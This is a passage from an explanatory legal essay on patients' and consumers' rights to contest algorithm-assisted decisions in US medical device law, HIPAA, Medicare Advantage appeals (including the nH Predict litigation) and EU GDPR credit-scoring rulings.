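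It is doubtful that the doctor will read the software's explanation. In its guidance, the FDA discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion. It won't exempt software for urgent decisions, because doctors would lack the time to check it, so a sepsis alarm is a device. A family doctor with a full waiting room may not have much more time. But the legal test is whether the software is intended to let doctors review the basis for its suggestions, so nobody has to show that they actually read the explanation.

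The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single specific answer failed the third criterion because it left the doctor nothing to choose between. The agency still reads the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. For example, a program may now recommend a single antibiotic. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the revision also moves the discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion.

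Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), Covington sees no fundamental shift toward deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without public comment. The change that matters most for patients is the one concerning software that gives a single answer, because a doctor who sees only one option can accept it without having to think about which of several fits.

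### Asking for a correction to the medical record

The closest thing to a right to contest comes from privacy law. The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers nearly all American doctors and hospitals, and section 164.526 gives patients a right to request an amendment to their records. The doctor can require patients to make the request in writing and give a reason. The doctor then has 60 days to act on it and can extend that once by up to 30 days.

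She may refuse on four grounds:

- the information is already accurate and complete;
- she did not create it, unless the patient has reason to believe that whoever did is no longer available;
- it is not part of the records that the rule covers, which are broadly medical and billing records and others used to make decisions about patients;
- the patient has no right to inspect it.

The man would have the most trouble with the first ground. If the entry reads "AI classification: benign", it is accurate, because the tool did report that. If the doctor wrote "benign mole" as her own finding, he has a better argument, especially once a biopsy has shown melanoma in the same spot. She could still reply that the note correctly records her judgement on the day, or that the mole has changed since.

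If the doctor refuses to amend the record, she must give the man her reasons in writing. He can then submit a statement of disagreement, and she can add a rebuttal, but must give him a copy. She must attach or link these papers to the disputed entry and include them, or an accurate summary, whenever she later discloses it. If she agrees to the amendment, she must make reasonable efforts to inform the people he names and anyone she knows has the information and might rely on it in a way that harms him.

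This gives him more than device law does. He gets a reply with reasons and possibly a correction, and he can complain to an outside body, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). But the same doctor can decide the request, and she doesn't have to examine the mole again. A correction changes only the record, so it helps mainly if another doctor or an insurer would otherwise rely on the original entry. A request made in the first week might at least make her reconsider.

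To dispute an AI tool's result, the patient also has to know that his doctor used one. Federal device law and HIPAA do not require her to tell him, although some states have their own rules. Texas, for instance, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to disclose it to their patients. HIPAA does entitle him to a copy of his records, normally within 30 days, and they may contain the photograph and the tool's result.

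### Discrimination through decision support tools

Suppose the man has dark skin and the tool is less accurate on skin like his. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals and many doctors' practices. An HHS rule in the Federal Register (2024) applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both AI and paper flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*.

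Section 92.210 prohibits providers from discriminating through their use of such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. These two duties have applied since May 2025.

The provision is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only insofar as they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include section 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule stands. Shortly before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of online compliance material had made the department's enforcement intentions less clear.

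It is uncertain how much of the rule applies to the lesion tool. The software uses a photograph as input and has no field for race, so a practice could argue that none of its inputs measures a protected trait. A lawyer might answer that a photograph of skin plainly records its color. If the duty to identify and reduce risks doesn't cover the tool, the man can rely only on the general ban, and he would have to show discrimination.

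A diagnostic tool can be less accurate on dark skin without anyone intending it, because its developers had too few images of dark skin to train it on. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In July 2026 HHS removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the older law on race, color and national origin. Section 1557 borrows its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so the change probably weakens claims about decision tools too, although HHS's announcement does not mention Section 1557. The department says it will still consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence of intentional discrimination. Data from performance monitoring could therefore support a complaint, but a gap in accuracy would probably not be enough by itself.

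Even a successful complaint would concern how the practice treats a group. But the 2024 rule also requires providers with 15 or more employees to have a grievance procedure for discrimination, which patients can use for individual cases. A small family practice may have fewer employees than that.

### Suing the doctor or the manufacturer

In a malpractice suit, the man would have to show that a reasonably careful doctor would have acted differently, for example by referring a changing mole to a specialist regardless of the software's output. He would also have to show that the delay harmed him. Ohio generally gives him only one year to sue from the time he discovers the injury, or should have discovered it. But a lawsuit would give him the power to demand evidence, including the tool's output, version and instructions. If the instructions warned doctors not to rely on the tool alone, his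 case against the doctor would be stronger and his case against the manufacturer weaker.

Whether a patient can sue the manufacturer of a diagnostic AI tool depends partly on how the tool reached the market. Federal law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a catheter that burst in a patient's artery, the Supreme Court held that this blocks most state-law claims over devices with premarket approval. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty. For AI, such a violation might be updating the model in a way that its change control plan did not allow.

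Most AI devices have 510(k) clearance, and the Court had ruled differently on such devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Because the 510(k) process mainly checks equivalence to an older product, clearance generally does not bar state claims. The law is less settled for De Novo devices, because the FDA attaches specific controls to each type. If the tool came through 510(k), as seems likely, the man can probably sue, though he would still have to prove a defect. The developer of exempt decision support software cannot use this defence, because its product is not a device.

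Patients therefore find it hardest to sue over the devices that the FDA examines most closely. Justice Scalia defended this in *Riegel*, arguing that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, while the FDA can weigh both. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, doubted that Congress had meant to take away the remedy of most injured patients when it passed a law to make devices safer. Scalia's argument is strongest when a jury would condemn a whole design because of one injury. It is weaker when a patient only wants someone to establish whether his own result was wrong, but American law gives him hardly any way to ask for that without claiming damages.

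## Appeals against algorithm-assisted denials of US health insurance

Unlike the man with the mole, a patient whose American health insurer refuses to pay for care can make the insurer reconsider and, if it still refuses, take the dispute to people outside the company. Official data show how often this happens, at least in Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the federal health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals directly, while Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that the government funds. About 33 million people had a Medicare Advantage plan in 2024.

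Medicare Advantage plans control spending partly through prior authorisation, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treatment. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, 99% of members need it for some services. Software can check a request against the coverage rules, flag it for refusal, or predict how much care the patient will need. The best-known prediction tool is nH Predict.

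### nH Predict and the Lokken lawsuit

After a hospital stay, many older patients need post-acute care, such as a few weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home. nH Predict, an algorithm owned by a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, estimates how much of this care a patient will need by comparing her with similar earlier patients. The estimate is a sensible starting point for planning her discharge, but it is a poor reason to stop paying for her care, because if it is the typical stay of similar patients, roughly half of them needed longer.

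Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a critic's account of the case, reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other patients or their families are suing, alleging that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors' judgement and threatened to fire staff who departed from its projections. The news site STAT reported that managers wanted rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so staff had almost no discretion unless the target was an average over many patients.

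UnitedHealth denies the allegations. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum describes nH Predict as a care-support tool and says qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary. The two accounts could both be partly true, since a doctor could sign every denial and still routinely adopt the software's date. In a separate suit, patients allege that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, denied claims in batches at about one per second. If so, those doctors' signatures did not amount to meaningful human involvement.

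No court has yet decided whether the allegations against UnitedHealth are true. Judge John Tunheim, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), dismissed five of the seven claims because the Medicare Act overrides state law on how insurers decide coverage. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed because, under the plan documents, "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted at least part of six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

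The court has yet to decide whether the case can proceed as a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and made a trial possible from about December 2027. Both dates may slip, because in September the court asked the parties to propose new deadlines. The plaintiffs seek compensation partly on the ground that members overpaid for a review by clinicians that they didn't get, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). Winning on that theory would not establish that any particular patient needed more days of care.

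### The steps of a Medicare Advantage appeal

Since January 2026 an insurer has had 7 days to answer a standard request, down from 14, and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. A doctor or another professional with relevant expertise must review the request before the insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. If the insurer refuses, the patient gets a written notice with the reasons. How she can appeal depends on whether the insurer has refused care in advance or is ending care she already receives.

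| Stage | Insurer refuses care in advance | Insurer stops paying for a nursing home stay |
|---|---|---|
| First appeal | The insurer, using a doctor who took no part in the refusal. Appeal within 65 days of the notice; answer in 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | A Quality Improvement Organization (QIO), an independent reviewer that works for Medicare. Appeal by noon on the day before coverage ends; answer normally by the end of the day after the QIO gets the records |
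| Second appeal | An independent review entity, also working for Medicare. The insurer must send the case; answer in 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | The same QIO. Appeal within 60 days; answer in 14 days |
| Third appeal | An administrative law judge, if about $200 or more is at stake. Appeal within 60 days | The same |
| Fourth appeal | The Medicare Appeals Council. Appeal within 60 days | The same |
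| Afterwards | A federal court, if about $2,000 or more is at stake | The same |

If an insurer refuses to approve care in advance and then rejects the patient's first appeal, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer. If the insurer is ending coverage of a nursing home stay, even the first appeal goes to an outside reviewer, and the insurer has to prove that ending coverage is right. But the patient may have only a day or so to appeal, perhaps while ill or confused. If she stays on and loses, she has to pay for the extra days herself. The Lokken plaintiffs paid as much as $70,000 for continuing care, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

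An appeal can succeed quickly. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company refused Darlene Buckner a place in a nursing facility on 15 November 2023, she appealed the next day, and she won on 18 November. Jackie Martin, another patient in the suit, apparently never appealed.

Frank Perry received a notice ending his coverage on 10 May 2023 and got it overturned on 13 May. Another notice followed on 15 May, and this time he lost two appeals. A new notice can be justified, since a patient's condition can change and no one can approve a nursing home stay indefinitely. But a successful appeal protects the patient only until the next notice, and Perry, who was frail, had little time to improve in the two days between them.

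The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth routinely issued a new denial after a successful appeal, and that it paid the few claims that reached the late stages so that none got to court. Patients suing Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, make similar allegations, according to *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025). Patients must normally finish all four appeals before suing, but Judge Tunheim excused the Lokken plaintiffs because finishing would be virtually impossible if their allegations were true. In *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), Humana's lawyers replied that the patients' own successful appeals proved that appealing was not futile. This is a good argument about getting care, but it does not address the complaint that an insurer can pay each persistent patient and keep treating everyone else the same way.

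### What happens to 1,000 denials

Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024, according to KFF, and wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those. Out of every 1,000 denials, then:

- 115 led to an appeal, of which about 93 succeeded at least in part and 22 failed;
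- 885 led to no appeal.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, but if people still appealed 11.5% of denials, about 77 of every 1,000 denials were reversed. This may not be a real fall from the earlier figure of 93, because the 2025 data leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers. KFF also weighted the data by membership, which gives more weight to UnitedHealth, an insurer with many members, few requests per member and a high denial rate.

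The results also vary widely between insurers. In 2024 Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of denials and won 51.0% of those appeals, whereas Centene's members won 95.5% of theirs. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for far fewer services, only 28.7% of appeals succeeded in 2022. The inspector general at the Department of Health and Human Services has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers reverse so many denials partly because any denial they uphold goes automatically to an outside reviewer, which gives them an incentive to look closely at the first appeal.

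### Whether the other 885 denials were wrong

The 90% error rate that critics often attribute to nH Predict comes, according to Potter, from the Lokken complaint. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, the 90% figure leaves out almost all patients.

KFF's figures cover many more appeals but have the same problem. Even if every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the number of wrong denials per 1,000 could be anywhere from 93, if none of the unappealed denials was wrong, to 978, if all of them were. It would be about 807 if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, but there is little reason to assume they were.

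People choose which denials to appeal. A doctor with limited time will probably appeal for the patient with the strongest case, and may accept a denial when a cheaper treatment would work just as well. Unappealed denials would then be correct more often than appealed ones. But some patients don't appeal because they are too sick, have no relative to help, or don't know that they can, and their cases may be just as strong. Selection probably lowers the error rate among the 885 unappealed denials, but the reversal rate alone isn't enough to tell by how much.

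KFF notes that a reversal may mean the original request lacked the paperwork to justify the service. If a doctor forgot to attach a scan and sent it with the appeal, the insurer's first decision was reasonable given what it had, but the patient still needed the treatment and had to wait for it. A reversal is therefore better evidence that the patient should have had the care than that the insurer or its software made a mistake.

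A better method is to re-examine a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general did this with 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the requests, or 130 in every 1,000, had met Medicare's coverage rules. Patients appealed about 75 of every 1,000 denials in 2019 and won at least 60 of those appeals. Even if all 60 were among the 130, roughly 70 of every 1,000 denials were wrong and were not corrected on appeal.

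This evidence suggests that roughly 8% to 14% of unappealed denials were wrong. That is far below the 80% reversal rate, but it is still a large number of people when insurers deny millions of requests a year. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and is now old, and because it would not count patients who needed care but whose doctors sent too little evidence. Neither the sample nor KFF's data show which denials involved an algorithm.

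### Rules on using algorithms to decide coverage

Federal rules require a Medicare Advantage insurer to consider the patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes when it decides what is medically necessary. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained that an insurer may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end her coverage on the prediction alone and must first reassess her condition. Nearly all the denials in the Lokken case came before January 2024, when the federal rules began to apply to coverage. CMS also proposed specific safeguards for AI in Medicare Advantage, but declined to adopt them in April 2025.

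California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires any AI or other software that insurers use to review requests to consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and not to rely solely on group data. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Regulators can inspect the software. Insurers may still use software to approve requests automatically, which seems sensible because patients rarely want to contest an approval.

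SB 1120 probably doesn't protect Californians in Medicare Advantage. Judge Tunheim held that the Medicare Act overrides state laws requiring insurers to evaluate claims individually, including one from California. In July 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California also interpreted the Medicare Act broadly, in a case about UnitedHealthcare's marketing (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*). State insurance laws such as SB 1120 also generally don't apply when an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself, and most workers insured through their jobs are in such plans.

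Other states have passed similar laws with the same limits. Since September 2025, Texas has barred reviewers from using automated systems to make adverse decisions, even in part. A Nebraska law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits using AI as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary.

### The WISeR model in traditional Medicare

In January 2026 CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year test of AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare. It operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and covers services such as nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Private companies use AI to evaluate the requests, and CMS says a qualified clinician must review every denial.

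A WISeR denial is harder to contest than a Medicare Advantage one. The doctor can resubmit the request, but a formal appeal is possible only after she has performed the service and billed for it (DLA Piper, 2026). To appeal the denial of a nerve stimulator, for example, she must first implant it and risk not being paid. If she is unwilling, the patient cannot appeal either.

The companies also have a financial reason to deny requests. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, a company can earn a payment for each denial unless it is overturned on resubmission or appeal. This gives the company a reason to avoid denials that it expects to be overturned, but it can still be paid for a wrong denial that the patient accepts. CMS adjusts payments for quality, including accuracy, but a low score cuts them by only 5% to 10%, according to the digital rights group EFF, which obtained internal records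 by suing the agency.

The same records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them denied more than it approved. This doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, since CMS chose services it considers vulnerable to fraud and waste. The delays are harder to defend, and patients can't appeal until they get a decision. Companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. At the University of Washington's medical system, approvals that had taken one to three days took 15 to 20, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell's *WISeR Snapshot Report*.

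Some members of Congress want to end Medicare's test of the WISeR model. A House committee voted in September 2025 to block its funding, but Congress left that provision out of the final spending law, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. H.R. 6361, a bill introduced in December 2025, would ban WISeR and similar experiments.

### Whether patients learn about the algorithm

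A Medicare Advantage denial notice must give specific reasons and explain how to appeal, but it doesn't have to mention that software helped produce the decision. SB 1120 requires insurers to describe their use of AI in their written policies, which few patients will read. Nebraska's law requires that members be told if reviewers use AI, but a patient can't learn from a general statement whether AI affected her own case.

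This matters less for winning an appeal than one might expect. The reviewer has to decide whether the patient needs the care, and the best evidence is usually a note from her doctor or therapist saying, for instance, that she can't yet get out of bed without help. She can get such a note without knowing anything about nH Predict, whereas the woman with the missed breast cancer needed her risk score.

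Knowing about the software could still help a patient choose her arguments. If she knew that the end date for her coverage came from a comparison with similar patients, she could ask her doctor to explain how she differs from them, and could object that the insurer had not reassessed her. But if the reviewer thinks she is well enough to go home, she will probably lose the appeal even if she proves that an algorithm chose the date.

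Knowing that an algorithm was used may matter more when a patient decides whether to appeal at all. If she believes that a doctor studied her case and found her ready to leave, she has some reason to accept the denial. She might be less inclined to defer to an estimate based on other people's stays. This knowledge is also essential for challenging the insurer's practice as a whole, since the Lokken plaintiffs could hardly have sued over nH Predict without knowing about it. A pending federal bill, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or deny using AI and similar technology, but an individual patient would not learn from these reports whether hers was one of them.

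## Credit scores and the GDPR's right to contest

A Medicare Advantage patient can appeal a denial without learning that an algorithm played a part in it. In the European Union, a bank that rejects loan applications by software alone must tell applicants so, and those it rejects can usually contest the decision. These rights come from the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018 and covers organisations of almost every kind. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the idea behind them to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone.

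The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. The most important rulings on automated decisions so far concern credit scores.

### The rules in Article 22

Article 22 applies if three conditions hold: there is a decision about a person, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on her or affects her "similarly significantly". Automated processing includes profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as her reliability. Cancelling someone's contract has a legal effect. For similarly significant effects, the GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention.

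Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excludes a great deal. It doesn't apply if a loan officer considers the score, reads the application and makes up her own mind. But human involvement has to be meaningful, so Article 22 still applies if she approves whatever the software suggests. This test matters most in the disputes over Uber's deactivation of drivers.

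Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that meet all three conditions. Article 22(2) allows such decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Stricter limits apply to health data and other sensitive data under Article 22(4).

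If a controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to give the person at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view, and to contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has held that they must include at least the same three rights. The right to contest therefore belongs to anyone subject to a decision made by software and permitted by the GDPR.

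| How the organisation decided | Does Article 22 allow it? | Can the person contest it under Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, under the contract or consent exception | Yes | Yes |
| Software alone, under a law that authorises it | Yes, if the law has suitable safeguards | Yes, through that law |
| Software alone, with no exception | No | No, but she can complain that the decision was unlawful |
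| A person who was meaningfully involved | Article 22 does not apply | No |

The last row implies, oddly, that Article 22 lets an applicant contest a rejection by an accurate computer but not a rejection by a careless loan officer.

Articles 13 to 15 are supposed to ensure that people know about automated decisions. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, for example through a loan application form. Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere, as a credit agency usually does. Both require the controller to inform her without waiting for a request, and Article 15(1)(h) also lets her ask. In each case, the controller must tell her that it makes automated decisions, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the decisions' significance and likely consequences for her.

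A lender gives the Article 13 notice when it collects the data, before it has made any decision, so the notice can only describe the system in general. An applicant who wants to know why the lender rejected her own application has to make a request under Article 15.

### Why it matters that Article 22 is a ban

A "right not to be subject to" automated decisions could mean that a bank may let software refuse applicants until one of them objects, or that the bank may not do so at all unless an exception applies.

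The difference is large in practice because most people don't object. Few Medicare Advantage patients appeal, even though their denial notices explain how, and a borrower who doesn't know that software turned her down is even less likely to object. If Article 22(1) were only a right to invoke, a company could avoid her objection by not telling her how the decision was made. A ban lets a regulator step in without a complaint and requires the company to show that an exception applies.

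In their guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities read Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a prohibition, as Rijo notes. The CJEU confirmed this reading in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), where it called Article 22(1) a "prohibition in principle" that nobody needs to invoke individually.

The ban and the right to contest protect people in different ways. A borrower who shows that no exception applied doesn't have to prove that the software misjudged her, because the bank should never have left the decision to software. But she still might not get the loan, because the bank can have an employee consider her application properly and refuse it again. If she instead contests a lawful automated decision, she can argue about whether she would repay the money, which is probably what she cares about most.

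### SCHUFA and the company behind the score

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses scores to predict how likely people are to repay a loan, based on how they compare with others who have similar characteristics. It sells these scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong.

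SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to name the factors it had used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she took it to court in Wiesbaden.

The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates a score. If it didn't, Article 22 would apply at most to the lender. In December 2023 the CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

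The court gave two main reasons. First, "decision" is a broad term that can include a calculation with significant effects, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is insufficient. Second, a narrower reading would leave borrowers without an explanation. SCHUFA would owe OQ no information about the logic of the score because, on that reading, it would not have made a decision, and the bank generally couldn't provide any because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

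Agencies therefore may not produce such scores unless an exception covers them. The only German provision that might have supplied an exception concerned the use of credit scores. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it qualified, partly because it regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies create them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, so its judgment did not in itself outlaw credit scoring in Germany.

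According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, whether a score can be a decision is less clear than whether SCHUFA produces it automatically, and the CJEU relied in its judgment on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. Another agency could argue that its clients treat the score as one factor among several. A borrower would struggle to prove otherwise, because the bank holds the evidence of how often it departs from the score.

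The judgment also leaves borrowers dealing with two companies. SCHUFA can correct a score, but only the bank can grant the loan, and it may not know why the score was low. If SCHUFA corrects inaccurate data, the GDPR normally requires it to tell the lenders that received the data. But the GDPR doesn't expressly require those lenders to reconsider an application they have already refused, so OQ might have to apply again.

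### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate her insufficiently creditworthy. She went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it hadn't already told her.

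In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had infringed Article 15. The agency had told CK little more than that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had told her nothing new. CK then sued the city.

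The Vienna court hearing this second dispute appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. In the expert's view she needed at least:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the agency gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information the agency gave CK suggested that her credit was very good, yet the actual assessment was that she could not afford €10 a month.

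In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions. Even if the system is complex, the controller must describe concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of her data it used. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people couldn't follow either.

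The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. For instance, the agency might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for five years instead of one.

Freiesleben and colleagues' objection to the usual explanation techniques applies here because a statement like this doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. It is more obviously useful for recourse, since CK could wait four years and apply again. But it could still help her contest the refusal by revealing a reason she can dispute. She might reply that she had moved for a better-paid job, and that a recent move is weak evidence of whether she can afford €10 a month.

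The court also held that a controller can't refuse to give an explanation simply because it believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets. It has to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. The court held that the GDPR rules out a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

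This is a sensible compromise, because an official can check the explanation against the real calculation without publishing the formula. But it is slow. The CJEU answered more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour.

### Later decisions in Austria

On 28 May 2025, an Austrian court applied the CJEU's judgment. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a credit agency had said that it held no specific scoring data on the complainant. The proceedings showed that it had sent companies two scores for the complainant, in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good creditworthiness. The agency had also claimed trade secrecy without submitting the supposed secrets to the court, despite repeated requests. The court gave it four weeks to provide a proper explanation or face enforcement.

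The case shows why it helps to have a judge examine claims of secrecy. The complainant could not have contested scores that the agency denied having, and could not have disproved that denial without help.

In another case, the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft automatically refused to supply a customer because of an automated rating from the credit agency KSV1870. According to the privacy group noyb, which represented the customer, nobody had told the customer about any of this. The Austrian data protection authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating scores for automated decisions without the person's explicit consent. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the order does not target scores that a human reviews. KSV1870 also had four weeks to explain, in terms an average person could understand, how it calculates scores and how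 each piece of data affects the result.

The ban achieved more than a contest could have, because KSV1870 might have responded to a contest by correcting that customer's rating and scoring everyone else as before. But the order may be easy to satisfy with a consent box. Someone who needs electricity will probably tick it, and then has to rely on the right to contest after all. However, consent under the GDPR must be freely given, so a supplier that offers no alternative would be taking a legal risk.

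A third case went worse for the consumer, who wanted to see the statistical criteria behind his score. He argued that they were his personal data because the agency had linked them to his age and place of residence. The Federal Administrative Court agreed with him on 14 November 2025. The agency appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court, and PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules* reports that the court ruled such inputs outside the GDPR.

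Suppose an agency assumes that 6% of people in the man's district fail to pay their bills. After this ruling, he probably can't demand the 6% figure as data about himself. He should still be able to find out that his district counted against him, because the duty to explain the logic of a decision is separate from the duty to hand over personal data. But he can hardly argue that the figure is out of date without knowing it.

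### How much transparency a contest requires

Lawyers have argued for years about how much controllers have to reveal. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that people were entitled only to limited, general information about a system. The GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding. They also doubted that Article 22 gave much protection, because it was ambiguous and limited in scope.

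In *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022), the legal scholar Emre Bayamlioglu argues that the right to contest determines how much transparency the GDPR requires. To contest a decision is to dispute its grounds, which a person can't do without knowing them. The information duties in Articles 13 to 15 must therefore extend as far as an effective contest requires.

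This approach also limits what controllers have to disclose. A borrower can't do much with source code, so there is little point in giving it to her. In an earlier paper, *Contesting Automated Decisions* (2018), Bayamlioglu listed four things she needs to know: the data that went into the decision, the rules or norms the system in effect applied to them, the context and further consequences of the decision, and who is accountable for it.

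The CJEU reasoned in much the same way in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It held that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view and contest the decision, and it relied partly on that purpose to determine what an explanation must contain. The judgment goes against Wachter and colleagues' reading on this point. Bayamlioglu's list still seems to go further than the judgment. An agency could perhaps satisfy the court by stating that a recent change of address lowers the score, but a borrower who wanted to dispute that rule would also need to know why the agency thinks it is justified.

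The SCHUFA ruling somewhat weakened the objection that Article 22 is too narrow, because a lender can no longer avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on decisions based entirely on the agency's score. It is still a good objection where a person actually weighs the software's advice, as doctors are supposed to.

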